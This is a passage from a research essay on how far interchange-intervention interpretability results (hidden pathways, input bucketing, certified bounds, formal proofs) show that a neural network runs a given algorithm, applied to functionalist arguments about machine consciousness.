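Both swaps succeed, and both create states that no input produces. Swapping h3 is harmless because the new state differs from the ordinary run on 5 only in h1, which nothing reads. Swapping h1 + h2 activates h2, which then supplies 4 of the 5 units of output, while h3 still holds the old value. A tester who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network normally carries its input in h1 + h2, but the swap would be fine for someone who only wanted to control the output. Grant and colleagues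 stress that whether a departure from normal states is harmful depends on the claim being made.

They also describe *dormant* changes, which have no visible effect in the cases a researcher tests but alter behaviour elsewhere. In one of their small networks, an intervention moves an input from class B to class A, as intended. If another part of the network then sends a signal of strength 0.8, the answer becomes class C, although a signal that weak never produces C in an ordinary run.

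### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues called the misleading kind of success an "interpretability illusion" and looked for it in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used indirect object identification, the task on which Sutter and colleagues later tested Pythia models. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8, a block that transforms the model's state at each word separately, contributed little to this task. Replacing the block's whole state with one from another sentence didn't help to change the answer. But replacing the state along a single direction, found by distributed alignment search, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average. When they removed the part of this direction that has no effect on later layers, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

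They ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. The swap changed the model's answer in 75% of cases, and still did in 63% after they removed the ignored part, as one would expect if the model really uses that direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" and to the evidence. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so a part can matter even if it doesn't change the answer by itself. That is reasonable, but it means this experiment doesn't show a hidden pathway producing high interchange-intervention accuracy.

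A second experiment came closer, with swaps that often succeeded in changing which fact a model recalled, such as making it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But Makelov and colleagues fitted a new direction to each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and that researchers should fit a direction to many examples and test it on others.

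Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for illusions would reject correct explanations. They apply it to h3 in the three-unit network, with 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. However, they get this result only because they shorten the direction and don't rescale it to length 1, although Makelov and colleagues' formula for a swap requires a direction of that length. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the objection fails. But the misleading direction h1 + h2 then passes too, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction in its hidden layer. The network is too small to show whether the check works, and the contrast within GPT-2 is better evidence that it does.

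A deeper disagreement is about what counts as the normal mechanism. One can describe the three-unit network as computing x − x + x, where it copies its input, subtracts the copy and adds another. On this description, h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 both carry the input, but their effects cancel until a swap changes one without the other. Wu and colleagues think such findings are facts about how a network represents things, and that methods should reveal them. Makelov and colleagues accept that parts can cancel but think this is an unlikely explanation in GPT-2. They still found misleading directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the directions don't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

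### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues suggest changing how researchers learn the alignment. For each swap, they work out which values the high-level variables should have afterwards. They then average natural states that have those values, and penalise the alignment for producing a state far from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy.

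They also tried it on artificial data with ten classes, this time training only on the distance from natural states. The earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. In a related test, alignments trained this way also worked better on classes they hadn't been fitted to.

The penalty treats harmless and pernicious departures alike, and Grant and colleagues say that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway. They had no reliable way to tell which departures were pernicious, and any method for doing so is hard to check without knowing the network's real mechanism.

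### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoid this problem by planting hidden pathways themselves. They use the language models GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a noun. In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" to refer to someone such as a king.

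Each planted unit measures how far a later layer's state extends in some direction. Liu and Chen set the unit's threshold a margin above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, and the unit fires only above that threshold. The pathways therefore stay inactive on every benchmark prompt, and the model answers as before. An intervention can still push the later layer past the threshold. To test whether a successful intervention depended on the pathways, Liu and Chen switch them off and repeat it. If the answer changes back, they label the original result a wrong-mechanism success.

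They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations and tested whether detectors could pick out the wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank them the wrong way round.

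The obvious way to detect these interventions is to measure how far the altered state is from natural ones. On the gender task, two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and every kind of planted pathway, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism usually produced states closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough for a planted pathway to alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

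The Mahalanobis distance, which allows for natural states varying more in some directions than others, gave inconsistent results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses this distance to flag unusual states. It labels a flagged state pernicious if the intervention has at least 10% of the effect the researcher is trying to explain. But genuine successes also have large effects, so this rule can't distinguish them from pernicious cases.

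### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own detector tests how the altered state affects later layers. It records the range of values that each later MLP unit takes in ordinary runs with the same answer. It then repeats the intervention with every unit clamped to its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. If the intervention's success depended on units taking values outside those ranges, most of the preference should disappear.

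This worked well for three of the four kinds of pathway, those in which at least some units leave their natural range. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 for every model. Some of these results were almost guaranteed, because Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success by switching off the planted unit, and clamping a planted unit that is always zero in ordinary runs has the same effect.

The harder test spreads a pathway's effect over 128 existing units, keeping each within its natural range. Clamping then has trouble for the same reason it does with the disc, where the point (r, r) is well outside the disc but clamping leaves it unchanged because each coordinate is within its range. Liu and Chen therefore tried first moving each later layer's state towards a local approximation of the natural states. The table gives each method's AUROC on these in-range pathways.

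| Model | Task | Distance to nearest natural state | Clamping | Moving towards natural states, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Small | Is/are | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Is/are | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Is/are | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
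| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Is/are | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The extra step helps a lot in most of the larger models, but on Qwen's gender task no detector was reliably better than guessing. Only 6 of the 24 configurations in that row had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

### What a trained alignment finds

Nothing in distributed alignment search favours the mechanism that the model normally uses. When Liu and Chen ran the search on models with planted pathways, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81 to 100% of its successes on the gender task. This range covers all four models and the three kinds of pathway that clamping detects well. For in-range pathways, the share of such successes was 6 to 25%.

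The search relied less on the planted pathways when the model's own signal was strong. On the is/are task, their share was at most 7% in GPT-2 for the same three kinds of pathway, but reached 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen also stopped the search from using the main directions in which natural states vary and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, the search still succeeded in 8 to 26% of cases, mostly through planted pathways.

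In GPT-2, adding a search penalty for unnatural states in later layers largely prevented interventions from succeeding through pathways that normal runs never use. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on these pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty didn't fix the restricted search, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from these pathways.

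These results show that high interchange-intervention accuracy can come from a mechanism that ordinary runs don't use, but not how often this happens, because Liu and Chen made the planted pathways strong enough to be attractive shortcuts. They also applied the clamping test to unmodified models to look for similar pathways. In GPT-2 and both Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on units outside their natural ranges. Even in a restricted search in Pythia-6.9B, which had to avoid only one main direction of variation and the direction found earlier, none of the 2,232 successes depended heavily on such units.

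Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, because its standard interventions looked almost entirely clean but those found by restricted searches did not. When the search excluded one main direction, 49 of 154 successes on the is/are task and 10 of 71 on the gender task depended heavily on out-of-range activity. All of these came from interventions at the last word of the prompt. Liu and Chen call them candidates because the real mechanism is unknown and later layers may compensate for the clamping and distort the result.

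The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that push units out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes from out-of-range pathways, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The test also covers only MLP units at the last word, so it would miss a pathway that ran through attention, the part of the model that moves information between words.

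### Hidden pathways and Olympia

Like Olympia's copies of Klara, a hidden pathway does nothing on the ordinary run. But the copies give Olympia the right counterfactuals, so a tester who puts 5 on the tape and gets 6 has learned something true about Olympia.

A hidden pathway can make a swap succeed even when the network's normal mechanism would not respond to the change. A tester who sees the swap succeed may then wrongly infer that the usual computation reads the swapped variable. In the three-unit network, changing h1 + h2 to 5 changes the output to 5, but the usual route through h3 still carries 1. The counterfactual about the output is true of the whole network only because of a unit that no input activates, whereas an ordinary tape can start Olympia's copies.

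Someone who thinks every counterfactual of the program counts can't dismiss an intervention's success only because the pathway is normally idle, since Olympia's copies are normally idle too. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* requires a computation's transitions to hold for all the inputs and perturbations over which the computation is defined. If the swapped state represents one of the program's states, the network has made one required transition correctly. But a sample of swaps supports a claim about the whole table only if the same mechanism handles the untested cases, and there is little reason to expect this of a pathway that switches on past a threshold. On this view, the success should support claims about very little beyond the state the tester created. Planting a silent pathway can also change what a network implements, as Maudlin's untouched metal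 can, even if every benchmark answer stays the same.

If only actual activity counts, the swap's success is irrelevant to whether the ordinary run was conscious, because the pathway it used did nothing on that run. This view could use the swap only as evidence of what caused the ordinary output, and it is weak evidence of that, because it would identify h1 + h2 as the cause when the signal went through h3.

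Someone who requires the active parts to support the counterfactuals should count an intervention that succeeds through the wrong mechanism as a failure, because the parts that produced the ordinary answer would not have produced the new one. Liu and Chen's clamping test is close to the check this view needs, but it is more lenient because it lets a unit do anything it does in ordinary runs with the same answer, including runs on other inputs. If a similar test let each part of Olympia do whatever it does on some tape, the copies of Klara could still take over.

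A stricter test could require units that were inactive on the base run to stay inactive, but then genuine mechanisms would fail too. For example, every hidden unit in the same-different network is at zero on the input 0000, so under this test no swap into that run could change the answer.

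## How well verified abstractions hold on untested inputs

Even a swap that works through the network's normal mechanism involves only one base input and one source input, so it doesn't resolve Geiger and colleagues' concern that some variables may exist only on a narrow set of examples. Such limits can exist even within the test set, because an average score may combine inputs where the algorithm fits the network perfectly with inputs where it hardly fits at all.

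### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these inputs with a graph. Each point is an input that the network answers correctly. They draw a line between two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable tested. A *clique* is a set of points that all have lines to each other, so every swap within it succeeds.

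Finding the largest clique in a big graph can take too long to be practical, and requiring a full clique would let a single failed swap break up an otherwise good set. Li and colleagues therefore accept sets with at least 98% of the possible lines. They start from each of the ten best-connected inputs, keep adding whichever input leaves the set densest, and stop when every possible addition would take it below 98%. The largest resulting set becomes a "bucket", and they repeat the search on the remaining inputs. They then train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

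Their simplest example is a version of GPT-2 Small that they trained to read six symbols, t0 to t5, and evaluate

((t2 ≠ t4) and (t0 ≠ t5)) or (t1 = t3).

The correct answer is (o1 and o2) or o3, where o1, o2 and o3 are the three comparisons. Each comparison is true half the time, and the model is right 99.7% of the time. Distributed alignment search found a direction in layer 7 that seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of about 0.78.

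The graph showed a clear pattern in the failures behind that score, whereas a noisy variable would fail at random. One bucket consisted mainly of inputs for which "o1 and o2" is false. On those inputs the answer is o3, so a direction that tracks only o3 behaves like a variable for the whole answer.

If the direction holds exactly o3, the expected accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. After a swap, the network combines the source's o3 with the base's "o1 and o2", while the high-level model's output is the source's answer. If the source's o3 is true, which happens half the time, both give "true". If it is false, they agree only when the base and the source have the same value for "o1 and o2". That value is true for a quarter of inputs, so the base and the source match in 10 cases out of 16, or 0.625.

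Swaps also succeed within the other bucket, where "o1 and o2" is true, but this is much weaker evidence because every answer there is "true" and no swap should change it. The failures come from swaps between the buckets.

Li and colleagues then treated "o1 and o2" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. They found one place in the network that held this variable almost perfectly and an earlier one that held it imperfectly. Sorting the inputs again showed that o1 was a separate part of the earlier signal. This recovered the structure of the formula and ruled out the equivalent formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" as the model's method. The procedure needs a task and a candidate alignment to start from, and Li and colleagues expect large buckets to be harder to find when several variables interact.

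### Positions in a list and the languages of cities

In their second task, Li and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked it who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the relevant sentence and uses it to retrieve the name. The researchers swapped the model's whole state at the last word in layer 15, using 512 prompts that it answered correctly.

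Only 24% of the pairs had a line between them. The dense bucket contained mostly questions about the first three sentences or the last one, while the questions outside it were mostly about the fourth to the ninth. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this weakness in the middle of the list by inspecting each position. Ordinary accuracy testing would miss it because the model answers more than 98% of these prompts correctly.

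A search for dense sets would be unlikely to find a large one by chance, because the largest clique in a random graph with 512 points and 24% of the possible lines would have only about eight members. If the questions were evenly spread across the ten positions, four positions would account for about 200 prompts.

The pattern also held for new prompts of the same kind. Interchange-intervention accuracy was 90% among prompts that Li and colleagues selected by position alone, and 98% among prompts that a classifier selected using features from a sparse autoencoder.

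The third task shows that a bucket with a high score can still be poor evidence. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for a set of directions that represents a city's language separately from its country or time zone. Accuracy on held-out cities was 14.3%. Sorting the inputs produced one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy. But swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would pass. They conclude that the directions do not represent language in general. The bucket in the list task is better evidence, because a swap between the first and last sentences should change the name.

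### Predicting errors on altered prompts

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) located variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct using ordinary prompts. They then tested whether these variables could predict which prompts the model would get wrong when the prompts were altered to differ in kind from the original ones.

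The five tasks required the model to identify the indirect object in a sentence, decide whether a price fell within a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter.

Huang and colleagues' main method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses the new prompt as the source of an interchange intervention. They copy the state that should hold the key variable from the new prompt into runs on ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. They then check whether those answers change as the algorithm predicts, given the model's own answer to the new prompt. For example, if the model answered the new prompt with the first name, the copied state should make it answer the others with the first name too. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't reach its answer to the new prompt by the usual method, and that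 answer is more likely to be wrong. The test doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new prompt.

They compared this with the probability the model assigned to its answer, and with a linear classifier they trained to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal state. Half of the answers in each test set were right. The table gives each method's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, for seven of the ten changes they tried.

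| Task | Change to the prompt | Model's confidence (best version) | Classifier on the last word | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object | Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country | Template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| City's country | Different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
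| Exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than earlier methods'. It also held up as the prompts became harder. In the city task, each prompt began with two worked examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.933. These fell to 72% and 0.739 with examples from Suriname. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries.

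These results suggest that the variables persist across many changes to the prompt, which supports the view that generalisation should help decide which mappings to allow. They don't show that the abstraction holds on altered prompts in general. With Chinese names, the model's accuracy on the indirect-object task fell from 98% to 83%, and counterfactual simulation predicts errors well because the variable often lacks its usual effect when the model is wrong. Researchers can therefore use counterfactual simulation to check a given new prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the abstraction will hold on prompts they haven't seen.

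A variable can also hold on untested inputs when the rest of the algorithm doesn't. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer states had high interchange-intervention accuracy but were poor at predicting errors. They think the model computes these states easily whether or not it then answers correctly. For the exam questions, the algorithm covered only how the model selects one of the listed options, so even a perfect result wouldn't explain how it works out the answer to a question about international law.

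### What a sample of swaps guarantees

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) works out what a tester can conclude from a limited number of interventions. The tester must first state two probability distributions, one for inputs and one for interventions. The true score is the average over both. If the tester fixes the number of tests, n, in advance and draws each test independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured score is within

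√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 3,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points.

This formula works for any score between 0 and 1. When each test either passes or fails, Asiaee also allows an exact calculation, which gives a much tighter bound if no test fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if 3,000 independent tests all pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

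Independent tests are easy to overcount when they reuse prompts. Pairing each of 55 prompts with every prompt, including itself, gives 3,025 swaps, but a single unusual prompt appears in 109 of them. Using each prompt only once gives 27 independent pairs, and if all 27 pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 11%.

Choosing the alignment after seeing the results also weakens the guarantee. If a researcher tries 100 alignments on the same tests and reports one that never failed, the standard correction raises the bound from 3/n to about 7.6/n. Stopping the tests as soon as the results look good causes a similar problem, so Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks the results.

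A guarantee for one distribution of tests needn't hold for another. Asiaee demonstrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits and a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each test, some of the kept units take their values from a run on another image. With the same networks and images, agreement between the simplified network and the original fell from 99.0% when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped to 68.9% when the chance was 50%. At the 10% rate, 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%, but none of the simplified networks Asiaee tried came close to 90% at the 50% rate.

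Changing the inputs can have the same effect. Suppose one tested prompt in 2,000 is in Turkish, and the algorithm fails on every Turkish prompt. Its overall failure rate could be as low as 0.05%, within the 0.1% bound, but it would fail every time for someone who writes only in Turkish. Likewise, the hand-built network that fails when one difference is more than 199 times the other would pass any number of tests on binary inputs.

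The old bound still helps if the two distributions are similar enough. If no input is more than ten times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the failure rate can be at most ten times as high, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. If some inputs are 1,000 times as likely, the bound rises to 100% and is useless. It is also useless if the new distribution includes inputs the old one never produced.

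Asiaee also points out that certifying a score doesn't show that it measures the right thing, because a swap that succeeds through a hidden pathway still counts as a success.

### The size of the input space

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, prompts of 20 tokens. Testing a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about one in 10^64 of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10^20 prompts and 10^40 ways to pair a base prompt with a source prompt.

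A tester can estimate a failure rate without covering the whole input space. The 3/n rule gives the same bound whether there are a million possible inputs or 10^94. But a failure rate of 0.1% across all 20-token prompts would mean about 10^91 failures. Someone who thinks every counterfactual of the program counts can't ignore these failures just because they are rare.

### Proofs about the weights

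A network's weights determine what it does on every input, so a proof about the weights could cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers also ran them all and found an average accuracy of 99.92%.

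The transformers pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to, which suggested a shortcut. For each sequence, one can construct simpler sequences that use at most three different numbers from it and keep the same largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original. Checking only the simpler sequences reduced the work from about 2^47 operations to 2^25, a factor of about four million, and still proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

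Shorter proofs relied more on the simple description of the network and gave weaker guarantees. With about 2^21 operations, the best approach proved an average accuracy of 70%, and some others proved less than 30%. The networks' actual accuracy hadn't changed, but the proofs had to assume the worst about every part they didn't explain. These worst cases can compound as a proof combines more parts, even if the real errors stay small. Gross and colleagues see this as a key obstacle to compact proofs. Their theorems concern only whether the final answers are right, so they don't prove that every internal swap would succeed.

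Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that reproduces its output. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network, give both the same input, and use a verification program to search a continuous region for any input on which the outputs differ by more than a set amount. If the program proves that there is none, the circuit matches the network to within that amount on the infinitely many inputs in that region, most of which nobody has tested.

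Researchers can also keep the circuit's input fixed and let the parts outside the circuit take any values they reach across a region of other inputs. This covers infinitely many interchange interventions, though only ones that should leave the output almost unchanged. Hadad and colleagues found that, in small image-recognition networks, circuits chosen by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the image.

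These methods are hard to apply to language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both lines of work are still limited to small models, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that exact verification methods scale poorly to attention layers. That paper instead aims to guarantee only that a finding about one input also holds in a limited region around it. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies one transformer block at a time, relative to a chosen set of prompts.

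Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that such proofs may currently establish little. They tested whether sparse autoencoders and similar networks still describe a language model accurately when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Verifying the whole model was too demanding, so they checked each layer separately, over a region around states they had observed there. At layer 6 of GPT-2, only 2 or 3 of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20, even after they retrained the autoencoder to make verification easier. The model itself may be part of the reason, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

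Another approach is to change the model so that it is easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a model the size of GPT-2, removes a step that rescales its internal states, and replaces some attention heads with short programs. The result is a verified circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks correctly on a stated set of 1,280 prompts. The guarantee covers only the altered model on those prompts.

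## How much fidelity on untested inputs a claim about consciousness would need

A guarantee that covers 1,280 prompts may be enough for someone who wants quotation marks closed correctly. But to claim that a network is conscious because it runs a certain algorithm, we need to know how far it can depart from that algorithm on all other prompts and still count as running it. The answer depends on which of the three views about counterfactuals we accept, and the view that every counterfactual counts has a strict version and a more lenient one.

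### Four standards

The strictest standard, *every-input*, requires a system to make the right transition from every state, on every input for which the algorithm is defined. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* comes close to this standard, although Chalmers leaves open whether to make an exception for "extraordinary environmental circumstances".

An *operating-range* standard makes that exception by requiring the right transitions only on inputs and in conditions that are normal for the system. Maudlin describes computationalism as requiring the machine table to be true of a machine under a description that identifies its internal states and its "parameters of normal operation". *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* similarly requires each state to "reliably" cause the right next one.

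An *active-parts* standard covers only alternatives close to the actual run, and only if the parts active on that run would have produced the right transitions. Klein could accept this standard. Kanai and Ma could too if they dropped their demand that active parts support the whole table, a demand that active parts rarely meet.

An *actual-activity* standard requires nothing beyond what happened. St Jules leans towards it, and Bishop relies on it when he argues that deleting a robot's unused branches leaves its experience unchanged.

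The table applies these standards to three machines running on tape 3, a conscious brain in which someone cuts a synapse that isn't in use, and a network that passed 99.9% of a tester's interchange interventions and failed the rest. "Yes" means that the system meets the standard. (For Olympia, this sets aside Chalmers's further demand that separate parts hold the machine's state and the head's location.)

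| Case | Every input | Operating range | Active parts | Actual activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armature alone | No | No, unless only tape 3 is normal | No | Same as Olympia |
| Olympia | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the armature's movement is the right kind of process |
| Olympia with the second block | No | No, unless only tape 3 is normal | No | Same as Olympia |
| Brain with a severed unused synapse | No, if the program includes that synapse | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
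| Network that passed 99.9% of swaps | No | Depends on the range and the failures allowed | Unknown | The score is irrelevant |

Under the every-input standard, cutting the synapse can end an experience, just as hanging the metal in Olympia's gears can. Most functionalists would want to treat the two cases differently. The metal ruins Olympia's response to every tape except one, while the cut removes only one of the brain's roughly hundred trillion synapses. But the every-input standard ignores how much has changed, because a single wrong transition is enough to fail it.

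The network doesn't clearly meet any of the standards. It fails the every-input standard because the tester has already found failures. The score isn't enough to establish whether it meets the active-parts standard, because a swap can succeed through a hidden pathway. A score of 99.9% could be good enough only under the operating-range standard, and only after someone specifies which inputs are normal and how many failures are acceptable.

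### Brains also depart from their programs

Suppose that Sam has a toothache because Sam's neurons run a certain program. Sam has not had a general anaesthetic, but one would stop the neurons from following the program. A functionalist can reply that an anaesthetic changes the machine, so its effects don't count against the claim that Sam's neurons run the program now.

This reply doesn't cover failures that ordinary inputs cause. A light that flashes about twenty times a second reaches the brain through the eyes, as any other sight does, but it can start a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy. If Sam has this condition and the program describes a healthy brain, Sam's brain would make wrong transitions on some of the program's inputs. Yet nobody thinks that people with this condition are unconscious while they read by a steady lamp.

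So either the every-input standard is too strong, or the program has to describe the seizure too. We could add the seizure to the table, along with the effects of anaesthetics and low oxygen. Sam's brain would then satisfy the table, because we wrote the table to fit it. But to run the same program, a silicon copy would have to have seizures under the same lights and stop responding when given the same drug. Functionalists wanted a description that leaves out this sort of biological detail.

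Functionalists could say that the copy's program is also sufficient for a toothache, even though its rows for flashing lights are different. That seems right, but it means those rows can vary without affecting the toothache. Functionalists then have to say which other rows can vary, and the operating range was supposed to answer that question.

Even Klara fails the every-input standard if we apply it literally. The adding program is defined for every binary number, but a Klara with 1,000 troughs can't add 1 to 2^1000 − 1, because the answer has 1,001 binary digits. Maudlin avoids this by making the row of troughs potentially infinite. Chalmers instead observes that a Turing machine with 10^200 squares of tape would be enough for anything in cognitive science. This is sensible, but a finite tape already limits the inputs.

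Chalmers raises a similar problem about lookup tables. Any table people could build would be finite, so it would eventually run out of entries. Whether it implements an automaton depends on whether we disregard its failures after that point. Chalmers asks whether the same problem applies to a human being, whose lifetime is also finite.

Noise is easier to handle. Brains are partly random, and Chalmers says that simple changes would extend his definition of implementation to programs with probabilities in them. Suppose the program for a toothache specifies that a certain kind of step goes one way 99.9% of the time and another way 0.1%. A network that departs from the usual step at random, once in a thousand steps, might be running the program perfectly. But including failures in the program would not help a network that fails on every Turkish prompt and nowhere else, even if its average were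 the same, because its failures would not be random in the way the program specifies.

We also have a reason to be more lenient with brains. We know that people are conscious without knowing which program they run, so if their brains depart from a proposed program, we can reject the proposed program instead of doubting that they are conscious. We can't do the same for a network if the argument that it is conscious depends on its running the program. The functionalist has to decide how much departure to allow based on a theory or on how much brains can tolerate, and the second option requires knowing which program in the brain matters.

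### Who decides what is normal

Maudlin's description requires only that the machine table be true under *some* choice of internal states and operating parameters. If any choice is allowed, we can declare tape 3 the only normal tape. The bare armature then meets the standard, and the second block makes no difference to Olympia. The operating-range standard therefore needs a rule for fixing the range.

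A functionalist who wants to exclude the armature has to include tapes that nobody plans to use, so the builder's intentions can't set the range of tapes. Whoever builds Olympia designs it around one run and may never intend to use another tape. If intentions set the range, the armature would have a toothache whenever its builder was interested only in tape 3.

The system's history might be a better way to set the range of inputs, since evolution shaped brains to work in certain surroundings and training shaped a network to work on certain text, but this raises a problem for computationalists. Maudlin says our best guess is that an exact replica of his brain, just brought into existence, would have the same conscious states. A computationalist has to agree, since the two brains are physically identical. But the replica has no history, so if history determined the range, the two brains could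 run different programs.

A range based on how often inputs actually occur has a similar problem. Suppose a company moves a network from English-speaking users to Turkish-speaking ones without changing its weights. The network then receives one of its old English prompts and processes it exactly as before. It would be strange if the same processing involved an experience before the move but not after.

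Physics can fix part of the range. A chip works within certain temperatures and voltages because its transistors keep their usual dispositions there, and we can find those limits without considering what anyone wants from the chip. This gives us a principled reason to ignore what would happen if the chip melted, and perhaps if Sam had an anaesthetic. It doesn't settle which inputs are normal, though, since every transistor can work normally while the network processes a Turkish prompt incorrectly.

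A theory of consciousness could determine which inputs matter. Under such a theory, for example, a state might be a toothache only if it would respond in certain ways to further damage, relief and distraction. Tests would then cover those responses, and failures on arithmetic or Turkish grammar might not matter. This seems the most promising way to set the range of inputs without appealing to anyone's purposes, but the theory's proponents would have to specify the responses before testing. Otherwise, they could exclude each failure after finding it.

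The active-parts standard needs a range too, because it covers alternatives "close" to the actual run. For Sam's toothache, a slightly stronger signal from the tooth is presumably close and a seizure isn't, but many cases fall in between. Limiting the requirement to nearby alternatives also raises Putnam's complaint that similarity is vague, a complaint Chalmers's definition avoids.

### Approximate preservation

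Instead of asking whether a system passes or fails, we can ask how far it is from the target. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* does this in the approximate version of its preservation theorem. Let B be a brain and M a computer that approximately reproduces its causal structure. Write d(B, M) for the distance between their causal structures and e(B, M) for the difference between their experiences. Kanai and Ma assume that, for the systems in question, there is a fixed number L such that

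e(B, M) ≤ L × d(B, M).

In other words, experience changes by at most L times as much as the structure does. So if d(B, M) is less than some small number ε, then e(B, M) is less than L × ε.

Suppose we measure the difference between two experiences on a scale where 0 means they are the same and 1 is the difference between having a toothache and feeling nothing. If the structures are 0.001 apart and L is 2, the experiences differ by at most 0.002, so the computer has very nearly the same toothache. If L is 1,000, the theorem only guarantees a difference of at most 1, so the computer could feel nothing.

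Kanai and Ma leave the distance open. It could combine differences in transitions, responses to interventions, the flow of information and other things. To see how much depends on this choice, consider a very simple distance. Give each input i a weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1, and then add up the weights of the inputs on which the two systems respond differently:

d(B, M) = Σ w_i × [B and M respond differently to i],

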